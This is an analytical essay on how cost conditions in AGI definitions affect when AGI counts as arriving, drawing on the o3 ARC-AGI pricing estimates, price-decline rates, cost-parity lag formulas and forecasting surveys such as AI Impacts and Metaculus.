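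The threshold doesn't list what "all-inclusive" covers, and whether an AI meets it could depend on whether the computing power for experiments is included. Suppose a team's pay and overheads come to 10 million dollars a year and its experiments cost another 90 million. An AI that replaced the researchers for 20 million would cost twice as much as they do. If experiments count on both sides, the totals are 110 million and 100 million, which most people would call comparable. An AI that cost 50 million would bring the total to 140 million, which is harder to judge. Including experiments makes sense for a safety threshold, since a lab that already spends 90 million on them is unlikely to reject an AI researcher over an extra 10 million.

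Google has a separate threshold, with no cost clause, for AI whose use has made progress in AI substantially faster than it has been historically. An expensive AI that sped up research this much would therefore still require precautions, though Google recommends a lower level of security for it than for full automation. An expensive AI that could replace every researcher but was too scarce to speed up research would meet neither threshold. Google also sets *alert thresholds* slightly below its main ones, and an alert threshold that ignored cost would cover such an AI.

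Elsewhere the framework sets its limit by what people can afford. A warning level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns the help that AI gives to "low to medium resourced actors", so an AI that helped only those with 500 million dollars to spend would probably not reach it. For weapons, a limit based on what people can afford is better than one based on a wage, for the reasons that apply to any single catastrophic act.

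In 2025, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, defined a *superhuman coder* using a share of a company's computing budget rather than wages or dollars. With 5% of that budget, the company could run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each doing the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

The definition still implies a price. Thirty times as many agents as engineers, each working 30 times as fast, do the work of 900 engineers for every one the company employs. If the company has 1,000 engineers and spends $10 billion a year on computing, 5% of that budget, or $500 million, must cover the work of 900,000 engineers, which is about $560 each per year. This is a tiny fraction of an engineer's salary, so an AI could reach cost parity with engineers long before it became a superhuman coder.

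The implied price also changes with the company. If the same company spent 100 billion dollars on computing, the AI could cost ten times as much per engineer and still qualify. It could also qualify if the company dismissed half its engineers, since the company would have to run only half as many agents. This may not matter much to a forecaster, who is asking what the AI would do for that company's research, but it would be a serious flaw in a contract or a law, because the company could change whether the AI qualifies without changing the AI.

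The AI Futures wording usefully specifies how many copies must be able to run and how fast, which most cost conditions leave out.

### One copy or a million

An AI that does one person's work for less than that person costs may not be able to do the work of a million people at the same price. Suppose the AI needs ten chips to do the work of one person who costs $60 an hour, and a chip rents for $2 an hour. One copy costs $20 an hour, well below the cost of the person. A million copies need ten million chips, most of which other customers are already using. The new users have to outbid those customers, which raises the rent for everyone.

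The AI stays at or below human cost until the rent reaches $6 an hour. In general, if a copy needs $m$ chips and $S(x)$ is the number of chips that owners will supply for this work at a rent of $x$, the number of copies that can run at parity is

$$\frac{S(w/m)}{m}.$$

If owners would supply four million chips at a rent of $6, then 400,000 copies can run at parity. Beyond that number, it's cheaper to hire a person. If engineers halved the number of chips each copy needs, parity would hold at a rent of $12, and every chip would do twice as much work. The number of copies at parity would rise to 800,000, or more if the higher rent attracted more chips. Improvements in efficiency increase the supply at parity by more than they reduce the price. Chip makers can also expand production, so the limit depends on the year, as prices do.

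If people still have to check the AI's work, their time limits output no matter how many chips are available. A person who spends ten minutes checking each attempt can check six an hour. If half pass, that person gets three accepted results an hour, compared with one when working without AI, so the AI can at most triple the existing workforce's output. If each check takes half an hour, the person gets only one accepted result an hour, and the AI adds nothing. Training more checkers takes years in fields such as medicine and law, and the most capable people to train are often those who already do the work.

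How many copies a definition should require depends on its purpose. A safety rule needs no minimum, because one copy could be enough for a catastrophic act. A labor threshold needs one because a few thousand cheap AI accountants would hardly affect the pay of millions of human ones. A ministry might consider the condition met when AI could do a tenth of an occupation's work at a total cost, including failed attempts, checking and adaptation, no higher than that of employing people. An assessor can't test this by running the copies, but can measure how many chips and how much checking one copy needs and compare them with the chips and qualified people available.

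## Choosing the date and allowing for falling prices

A cost condition also has to specify when to compare the costs. Suppose a laboratory demonstrates a system in January that does every office job at 100 times the cost of human workers. It starts selling the system in June, and two years later it sells a successor that does the same work at the same cost as human workers. A definition could date AGI from the demonstration, the first system's release or the successor's release.

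The choice of date makes little difference if the parity lag is short. A forecaster who wants to know whether AGI will arrive before 2050 will rarely get a different answer from dates a few months apart. But if the lag is nine years, a labor law that takes effect at the demonstration comes nine years too early. The choice therefore matters mainly if, as Grace suggests, the any-cost machine could arrive years before the human-cost one. Safety rules need the earlier date whatever the lag, because a single dangerous run could happen on the first day.

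### The length of the lag

Suppose a system first does a piece of work at $k$ times the human cost, and the price of that work falls by a factor of $f$ each year. After $t$ years, the AI costs $k/f^t$ times as much as a person. Parity comes when that ratio is 1, so $f^t = k$, and taking logarithms gives

$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln f}.$$

A system that starts at 100 times human cost reaches parity in 2 years if its price falls tenfold a year and in 2.9 years if it falls fivefold. AI Impacts' ten-billion-dollar machine, which costs as much as 100,000 workers, would take 5 years at the first rate and 7.2 at the second. The rate of decline matters much more than the starting price. Making the system ten times as expensive adds only one year at the tenfold rate. If the price fell by a factor of only 1.5 a year, the system that starts at 100 times human cost would take more than 11 years.

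The formula assumes that human pay stays constant. If pay halved every year while the AI's price fell tenfold, the gap would shrink only fivefold a year, and the lag would grow from 2 years to 2.9. A definition that uses wages from a fixed base year avoids this.

It also assumes that the whole cost of the AI falls, but the cost of checking its work may not. In the earlier example of a 60-dollar task with a ten-minute check, the AI reaches parity when an attempt costs 20 dollars to run. If an attempt costs 6,000 dollars at first, its price has to fall 300-fold rather than 100-fold, which takes about 2.5 years at the tenfold rate. With the half-hour check, the AI would have to run for free to reach parity, and a price that falls by a constant factor never reaches zero. A rising success rate would shorten the lag in both cases.

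### The o3 preview and ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles, published by the AI researcher François Chollet in 2019, that most people find easy. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests how well AI adapts to unfamiliar problems, now maintains it. OpenAI's language models scored 0% on it in 2020 and 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI let the foundation test a preview of its o3 model on 100 non-public puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the preview scored 75.7% with 6 attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which took about 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize described this as arguably close to human-level performance on these puzzles. It had paid people about $5 per puzzle to solve them.

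OpenAI had not set a price for the preview, so ARC Prize estimated one and has since changed the estimate twice. Ord (2025) gives the original and revised figures for the cheaper setting, and Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* gives them for the more expensive one.

| Date of estimate | Price list used | 6 attempts, per puzzle | 1,024 attempts, per puzzle | Multiple of the $5 human cost |
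|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Provisional | About $20 | About $3,400 | 4 and 680 |
| March 2025 | o1-pro | About $200 | Up to $30,000 | 40 and 6,000 |
| December 2025 | o3-pro | $26 | $4,560 | 5 and 900 |

Ord wrote in April 2025 that many people had told him the price would quickly come down, but that it had gone up tenfold. The preview had not changed, however, and the December revision reversed most of the increase. ARC Prize's page still lists an unrevised $66,772 for the cheaper setting on 400 public puzzles, ten times the $6,677 that Willison (2024) recorded in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* when the result came out. At the o3-pro price, that run would have cost about $8,900.

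ARC Prize predicted in 2024 that such abilities would become competitive with human work "within a fairly short timeline", and this proved true for these puzzles. The forum post *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% for $0.49 a puzzle, about a tenth of the human cost, 11 months after the preview. If the price fell at a steady rate, it reached the human cost of $5 four to seven months after the preview, depending on which of the three estimates is right.

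The higher score took longer to reach at human cost. According to the same post, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 87.5% for a presumed $44 a puzzle, about nine times the human cost. In 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% for $0.52 a puzzle, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. The o3 preview had cost nearly 9,000 times as much for a lower score. If costs fall tenfold a year, the formula gives a lag of about three years for a system that starts at 900 times human cost, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came out less than a year and a half after the preview.

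Prices fell this fast because newer models needed far less computing. The preview's expensive setting used an average of 57 million tokens per puzzle (a token is a word or part of a word, and developers charge by the token). Nobody sells that much output from a leading model for 52 cents, so Gemini 3.1 Pro must have used a tiny fraction as many tokens.

This is good evidence that the lag can be short, but only for a benchmark. Developers could work toward a test they knew about, and the preview had trained on 75% of its public training puzzles. ARC Prize noted in December 2024 that a large collection of programs from a public competition, each using little compute, could together score 81% on its private puzzles. Narrower methods could therefore already solve these puzzles at a low price, which may not be true of most office work.

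The case also shows why a product's release date can mislead. OpenAI released a model called o3 in April 2025, but it was not the model that had set the record. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles. OpenAI confirmed that the public version had less computing available per question, and it had also tuned that version for chat. Dating the ability from the April release would wrongly imply that the public could use the record-setting system, which nobody outside OpenAI could.

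### Efficiency as part of intelligence

After testing the preview, ARC Prize required every reported result to include efficiency, because a score now depended on how much the tester was willing to spend. When it launched its next test, ARC Prize (2025) wrote that systems like the preview had gone from "zero to one" on fluid intelligence, the ability to handle new problems, but were "highly inefficient". A month later, it called efficiency "the key differentiator" as systems grow more powerful.

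The argument is plausible, because if two systems solve the same puzzle and one has to examine a thousand times as many possible solutions, the other has a better idea of where to look, which is part of what people mean by intelligence. ARC Prize did not think the preview's scores came from brute force alone, since no amount of extra computing would have taken GPT-4 to the same level. Simply enumerating possible answers had reached about 50% on the puzzles years earlier.

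But a dollar figure is a poor measure of that kind of efficiency. It includes chip rents and the developer's profit, and for the preview it changed tenfold in three months although the model stayed the same. ARC Prize describes cost as an initial proxy. The number of tokens would be a better measure, though still imperfect, because a token takes more computing in a large model than in a small one. ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of the test, counts the actions a system takes.

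ARC Prize also does not make human cost a condition for AGI. It concluded that the preview was not AGI because the preview failed some very easy puzzles, including about 9% of the public ones even at the expensive setting. It proposes that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. That test sets no limit on cost, so ARC Prize's position fits a definition that allows any cost, with the price reported beside the score.

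ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Spread over 100 puzzles, that limit would allow $100 each, 20 times what a person costs. Whether a system meets such a limit depends on the price estimate. The preview's cheaper run on the 100 private puzzles cost about $2,000 at the first estimate, $20,000 at the second and $2,680 at the third, so it would have exceeded the limit only at the second.

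### Cheaper abilities and a more expensive frontier

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how fast such prices fall more generally. They multiplied the number of tokens that models used on three benchmarks by prices between April 2024 and November 2025, taken from archived web pages. They kept the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, and estimated how the cost of reaching a given score had changed.

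The cost fell about fivefold a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and nearly twelvefold on a mathematics test. It also fell nearly fivefold on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, but that estimate rests on 13 data points and is consistent with no fall. This uncertainty matters because SWE-bench is the closest of the three to paid work. The cost of reaching the highest GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, while that of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

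Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose between threefold and 18-fold a year. Both trends can hold at once. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the token price falls tenfold, but the next small improvement takes 100 times as many tokens. The new record then costs ten times as much as the old one did, even though the old score has become cheaper to reach.

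For someone who has to choose a date, the fall in the cost of a fixed score suggests a short gap between an any-cost definition and a human-cost one. The rising cost of records suggests that the gap grows with each new ability. The lag formula can combine the two. If each year's record costs $g$ times as much, relative to human work, as the previous year's, its lag is longer by

$$\frac{\ln g}{\ln f}$$

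years. With $g = 3$ and $f = 10$, each year's record takes nearly six months longer to reach parity than the one before. With $g = 18$ and $f = 5$, it takes 1.8 years longer, so abilities demonstrated one year apart would become affordable almost three years apart.

That calculation could overstate the problem, because newer systems also do work for which people charge more. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* allows for this by dividing the cost of running an AI agent on a task by the time a person would need to do it, which gives an hourly cost. If the length of the tasks AI can do triples each year, and the cost per task also triples, the hourly cost stays the same.

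Ord used a METR chart showing how the length of software tasks an AI can complete with a 50% success rate increases with spending. At their most economical, the AI agents cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, well below a human engineer's $120. They became much more expensive near the limit of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks.

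Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and expects practical use to fall further behind what AI can do in principle. But he doubts some of the numbers, because METR's prices for the OpenAI models were estimates that could be several times too high.

Even o3's figure implies a short lag if prices fall as fast as Gundlach and colleagues found. Because o3 fails half the time, an hour's worth of successful work costs about 700 dollars before checking, roughly six times what the engineer costs. If prices fell fivefold each year, o3 would reach parity in about 13 months. The lag would be long only if new abilities started at far higher multiples of the human cost.

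Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes a similar point in reply to Ord. Every model in his comparison was at the frontier when it came out, so the comparison doesn't show how much cheaper the same ability became afterwards. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% on a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, and the same score cost roughly a third as much. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given ability generally falls fivefold to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 would cost $500 two years later.

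Epoch AI also gives reasons why the fall in prices might slow. A model may need some minimum size to work well as a general agent, and small models trained to imitate larger ones seem to be more brittle. These small models also do unusually well on benchmarks, so the measured fall may be faster than the real one. A slowdown could add years to the lag. If a price that starts at 100 times human cost falls tenfold in the first year and then only halves each year, parity takes about 4.3 years, compared with 2 if the price keeps falling tenfold each year.

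Later tests give mixed evidence. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), which gives agents long computing tasks, the strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, was by far the most expensive, and GPT-5.6 Sol cost about a sixth as much. A solution found in the third hour cost $708, compared with $90 in the first, which fits Ord's claim that longer work costs more per hour. By contrast, *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) finds that cheap models match the flagship models of three months earlier on most tests of professional and agent work. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of ordinary digital tasks, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both passed 54.55%, but Opus's token costs were 37% of Fable's.

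### Price per token and price per completed task

Most of these results come from following the cheapest model that reaches a particular score. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, instead built a price index for the whole market, as a statistical agency might for computers. He combined 21,024 posted prices with a scale of ability estimated from benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token for a given level of ability fell about 40% (a factor of 1.7) a year, though it did not fall in the last seven months of that period.

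But an employer pays for finished work, and Zhu could not establish whether its price had fallen. He multiplied each model's price by the tokens it used on a standard set of tasks and calculated the trend in three ways. Two estimates showed a rise and one a fall, and all three were consistent with no change. The main problem was that the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which he had to apply to every earlier month. An earlier version of the paper included a result for the price per completed task, but Zhu withdrew that result.

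Zhu's findings therefore support neither a short gap nor a long one. They also do not contradict Epoch AI, which reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. Zhu explains that this estimate is based on the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance, and that his data on completed tasks cover only 14 of the 87 models Epoch AI used. An employer will also look for the cheapest way, so Epoch AI's approach is better suited to a parity test.

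The table applies the lag formula to the different rates. A starting price of 10,000 times human cost matches AI Impacts' example of a system that is expensive and slow.

| Yearly fall | Source of the rate | Lag from 100 times human cost | Lag from 10,000 times human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, highest science scores | 1.3 years | 2.7 years |
| 13-fold | Epoch AI, cheapest route | 1.8 years | 3.6 years |
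| 10-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, upper end of their main range | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, lower end of their main range | 2.9 years | 5.7 years |
| 1.7-fold | Zhu, price per token | 8.7 years | 17.4 years |

New human-level abilities would probably start nearer the top of the table, because the cost of the highest scores fell fastest. No one knows how long those rates would last, and none of them is based on the full cost of finished work in a real job.

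### Putting the date into the definition

A definition can record the date and price of the first demonstration as well as the date of parity. If it uses a release date, it should require the released product to repeat the demonstration, which the public o3 could not do. The result should remain provisional until the developer publishes a price.

The definition should also let a different system complete the test. The o3 preview never reached parity on ARC-AGI-1, but its successors did. Zhu found that posted prices for existing models fell by only about 7% a year and the rest of the decline came from new models. At that rate, a single model starting at five times human cost would need about 23 years to reach parity. Assessors should therefore repeat the test on the cheapest capable system at regular intervals, perhaps every six months.

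A ministry that needs time to prepare might want to count a system before it reaches parity because it expects the price to fall soon. It can set a higher cost limit from the start, and should not rely on a developer's forecast, since the yearly rates in the table differ by a factor of 18. If prices fall by a factor of $f$ each year, a limit of $f^t$ times human cost gives $t$ years of notice. At a fivefold yearly fall, two years of notice requires a limit of 25 times human cost. The same limit would give about 17 months of notice if prices fell tenfold a year, and about six years if they fell by a factor of only 1.7.

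## Putting the condition to forecasters

A ministry that wants a date for its labor threshold needs a forecast. The forecasting question needs the same parts as any definition with a cost condition, plus *resolution criteria*, the written rules a judge uses to decide whether the forecast came true. Surveys and forecasting sites have included such questions for a decade, with and without a cost clause, and the typical answers range from 2026 to 2164. The cost clause seems to account for very little of that spread.

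### Tests with no price

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, has two well-known questions about AGI. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked when a developer would announce a system that passes four tests. Metaculus (2023) gives the "stunning diversity of opinion" in surveys of experts as the reason for asking. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) followed seven months later with four harder tests. Both questions require a single unified system to pass all four tests, so a developer can't qualify by bundling specialized programs.

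| | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot contest | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and common sense | 90% on sentences whose pronouns can only be understood with common sense | 75% in every subject of a broad exam, and 90% on average |
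| Mathematics or programming | The 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | 90% of interview-level programming problems |
| Game or physical task | All 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, within 100 hours of play | Assembling a complicated model car from its instructions |

None of the tests has a price limit. AI Impacts' ten-billion-dollar machine could hold the two-hour conversation for about $2.3 million and play the game for 100 hours for about $114 million. Its developer would have to pay only once. Both questions therefore use an any-cost definition, though their tests cover much less than most cognitive work.

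The community's median dates have moved as follows. The spring 2026 figures come from copies of the site kept by Longterm Wiki.

| Date of copy | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Spring 2026 | April 2028 | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

Between 1,700 and 1,900 people had forecast on each question. In October 2025, the middle half of the forecasts for the first general AI ran from October 2028 to June 2045. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money prediction market that copies the question and its criteria, showed an expected date of 2036. Manifold's date differs from Metaculus's partly because Manifold reports an average, which a few very late dates can make later, while Metaculus reports a median.

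The forecast date for weakly general AI moved ten months later over nine months in which AI improved a great deal. The SAT rule is one likely reason. Developers train leading models on most of the public internet, so a model's training data may include far more than ten SAT exams, which would make it ineligible however good it is at mathematics. The question also names the Loebner Prize, which has ended, and a question that names tests is easy to judge only while those tests still make sense.

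### An earlier date for a harder question

Another Metaculus question, *In what year will there will be High Level Machine Intelligence*, does include a cost clause. It concerns machines that can do "every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers". In July 2026 the estimate was April 11, 2028, four and a half years before the date for the first general AI, even though this condition sounds much harder to meet than passing four tests.

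Scope explains some of this. The cost question covers only cognitive tasks, so it doesn't require a robot that can assemble a model car. A forecaster who expects machines to outperform every lawyer and programmer in 2028 but to handle small parts poorly until 2032 could consistently give both dates.

The date is also four months earlier than the one for weakly general AI. Scope can't explain this, because the tests for weakly general AI need no body and, apart from the SAT rule, a machine that beats people at every cognitive task should pass them all. The other explanation is that different people answered. The cost question came from the community around Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, which shows a median of January 2033 when only four people had replied. A few new forecasters could move such a median by years.

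The survey itself drew more people, 421 according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, mainly through posts on X or a newsletter from the group AI Digest. Nearly three quarters reported professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040, although the definition required machines to be cheaper than people and seemingly included physical work. They expected this harder milestone two years earlier than the Metaculus crowd expected its four tests to be met, so the choice of respondents can affect forecasts more than the question's requirements do.

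That comparison is safer than the one with April 11, 2028, because Longterm Wiki's copy from spring 2026 shows the same date for weakly general AI. The match could be a coincidence or a display error. If it is an error, the cost question may never have had the earlier date.

People also sometimes drop the cost clause when they report the results. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the same survey's median of 2030 but defines HLMI as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Epoch AI's description covers every task and requires AI to be cheaper than human workers. Someone who read the two descriptions separately might think they came from different surveys and conclude that a cost clause makes no difference to the forecast.

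### One cost clause and two dates

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about HLMI four times since 2016. It recruited researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and, from 2023, in one journal. The 2022 survey had 738 participants, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the October 2023 survey had 2,778, after AI Impacts expanded from two publication venues to six. Researchers from the new venues held similar views to those from the original two, so the expansion didn't change the results.

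High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better ...". Respondents are asked to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to think about feasibility, not adoption.

AI Impacts also asked about *full automation of labor* (FAOL), the point at which unaided machines can carry out every occupation "better and more cheaply than human workers". The jury exception and the instruction about feasibility also apply here. In every survey, researchers put the two milestones decades apart, even though jobs consist of tasks and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

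| Survey | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Year with a 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2024 figures come from a survey that AI Impacts ran in December of that year and published more than 18 months later, in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, received 2,052 replies and analyzed 1,580. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies publish less than they used to.

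Since both questions have the same cost clause, the clause can't have caused the gap. Grace and colleagues don't know what did. They point out that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, respondents also had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate may well lead people to give a later date.

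Sarma and colleagues report the 69-year gap beside Müller and Bostrom's wording for HLMI, which has no cost clause, so the gap looks like evidence about cost. But both milestones in the survey that produced the number required machines to be cheaper than people.

The form in which forecasters give their answers can move the date by many years. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the chance of HLMI by fixed years, such as 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. It asked the others for the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In 2023, respondents given fixed years put the 50% point 34 years away, while those given fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. The statistical method also affects the result. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, and Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*,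 notes that both steps involve judgment.

AI Impacts' questions about single tasks come closer to leaving out cost. The 2023 survey included 39 of them, such as folding laundry and building a payment website. A task was "feasible" if one of the best-funded labs could, if it chose, get AI to do it within a year. Under that definition, a machine that folds a shirt for a thousand dollars could count. But the tasks are much narrower than occupations, so comparing their forecast dates with the date for surgeons wouldn't isolate the effect of cost either.

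### A survey without the clause

In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans when machines would be able to do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human (today)". This definition has no cost condition, but unlike the AI Impacts definition, it fixes both the tasks and the human standard in the year of the survey. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports that the median respondent gave a 54% chance by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. When Zhang and Dafoe combined the answers using AI Impacts' method, the date for a 50% chance was 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers surveyed in 2016.

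The question left out cost, required "almost all" tasks where AI Impacts required every one, and required only the median person's standard. All three changes make the milestone easier to reach. The respondents were also ordinary Americans rather than AI researchers.

Zhang and Dafoe suspect that the definition doesn't explain the earlier date. They think the 35-year difference is too large, and they say they got similar results with the researchers' definition in a 2017 pilot survey. But the pilot wording they print describes computers with "the intelligence of an average human being", which has no cost clause and is a much lower standard than the researchers' definition. The pilot therefore can't show that the public would give early dates for machines that must also be cheaper than people. The answers of their 195 respondents with degrees in computer science or engineering are better evidence.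 These respondents answered the same easy question and still gave a median chance of 50% by 2028, so even technically trained members of the public were far more optimistic than the researchers.

AI Impacts warns of a similar problem in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2019 but reworded the definition of HLMI, which limits comparison with the earlier answers.

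None of these surveys varied the cost clause alone, and no published experiment seems to have done so. The clause probably has a small effect compared with other differences between surveys. At the rates in the earlier table of falling prices, a system that starts at 100 times human cost reaches parity in one to nine years. If forecasters expect something similar, adding "at no more than human cost" should move their dates by less than a decade. Changing how people enter their answers moved the 2023 date by 17 years, and asking about jobs instead of tasks moved it by 69. The effect of the cost clause would therefore be hard to detect by comparing two surveys with different wording.

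### Five times the cost of a person

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has written the most precise cost clause of any large survey. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey in April and May 2026 that defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
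- It has "an inference cost no more than 5x the cost of equivalent human labor".

Setting the limit at five times human cost avoids disputes over what "roughly" means, and counting only inference costs excludes training. The institute specifies 2025 for the professionals' performance but gives no year for their pay. It is also unclear whether the cost of equivalent labor allows for failed attempts and for the people who check the AI's work.

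Under this definition, the system arrives before most employers would use it. The lag before it reaches cost parity depends on how fast its price falls. A system at five times human cost would reach parity in about eight months if its price fell tenfold a year, in one year if it fell fivefold a year, and in three years if it fell by a factor of only 1.7 a year. A forecaster who wants to know when workers will be replaced could add that lag to the survey's answer.

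The institute asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of its panelists will agree that such a system exists, and for the year this will happen if it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance and, if it happens, a median year of 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and three quarters before 2065. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

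These dates look earlier than they are because they leave out the 20% chance of no agreement before 2100. Treat the experts' figures as one person's forecast. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches

$$\frac{0.5}{0.8} = 62.5\%,$$

which is halfway between the 2050 and 2065 points, or about 2057. The AI Impacts date of 2042 has no such condition, so the difference between the two surveys is nearer to 15 years than eight. The institute's AGI doesn't have to do physical work and may cost five times as much as a person, both of which should make it arrive sooner than HLMI. Its later date must come from something else, perhaps the high standard for each occupation, the need for a commercial product or the mix of people on the panel.

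Using a panel's opinion as the test avoids having to test an AI in every office job, but it measures what experts believe, and they may disagree about costs that only the developer knows. A footnote in the same report also describes a milestone without a cost clause, reached when the first commercial system outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Quoting one definition with the other's date would repeat the mistake made with HLMI.

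### The cost step in a ten-step forecast

Unlike a survey answer, which is a single number, a forecast built from separate steps lets readers remove the cost condition and see how the estimate changes. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached their estimate for 2043 by multiplying ten probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it. They interpreted the contest's "roughly human cost" as $25 an hour, the figure Beckstead had used in the earlier contest.

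| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Inference costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Chip and power production grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't stop it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars don't stop it | 70% |
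| Pandemics don't stop it | 90% |
| Depressions don't stop it | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The cost condition is the least likely step, and dividing out its probability raises the total from 0.4% to 2.5%. That estimate would apply to an AI that can cost any amount but still has to run everywhere. This is an odd combination because an expensive system needs more chips for each copy, so the probability of the chip step should then be below 46%.

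Dropping scale as well makes more sense, because an any-cost definition limited to cognitive work needs neither robots nor a huge increase in chip production. Removing those steps and the cost step leaves a probability of about 9%. The contest judges' own estimates ranged from about 10% to about 45%, though they were for the version with a cost clause. The other probabilities would change too. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave regulation a 30% chance of stopping AGI partly because they imagined its costs falling rapidly and workers fearing for their jobs. A single machine in a laboratory might frighten fewer people, so 9% could be too low.

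#### Where the 16% comes from

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a human brain performs between $10^{20}$ and $10^{21}$ operations a second. They are 80% confident that AGI will need between 10,000 times less and 10,000 times more computation than that. In 2023, they estimated that computer hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain, and they expect it to improve by no more than about a hundredfold within 15 years. Hardware would then still be at least 1,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain, so AGI could reach $25 an hour only if it needed at least 1,000 times less computation than a brain.

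If $x$ is the number of factors of ten by which AGI's needs exceed the brain's, the condition is

$$x \le 2 - 5 = -3.$$

A bell curve with 80% of its weight between $-4$ and $4$ has about 17% below $-3$, close to their 16%. This is only a rough reconstruction, because they combined whole distributions.

The result depends mostly on the brain estimate. Centering the same bell curve on $10^{16}$ operations a second, Cotra's central figure for a transformative model, raises the probability of the cost step to nearly 70% and the product of all ten steps to about 1.7%. That is four times the original estimate but still low, because the other nine steps would limit the product to 2.5% even if the cost step were certain.

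Chip prices matter much less. Suppose a chip performs $10^{15}$ operations a second, about what Nvidia's H100 can do, and rents for $2 an hour. A budget of $25 an hour rents 12.5 chips, which perform about $10^{16}$ operations a second. That is 8,000 to 80,000 times less than the essay's figures for the brain, so running an AI that needed as much computation as the brain would cost $200,000 to $2 million an hour. This roughly agrees with the essay's hardware gap. Tripling the rent or cutting it to a third would change the gap by only a factor of three, while the essay's range for how much computation AGI needs spans a factor of 100 million.

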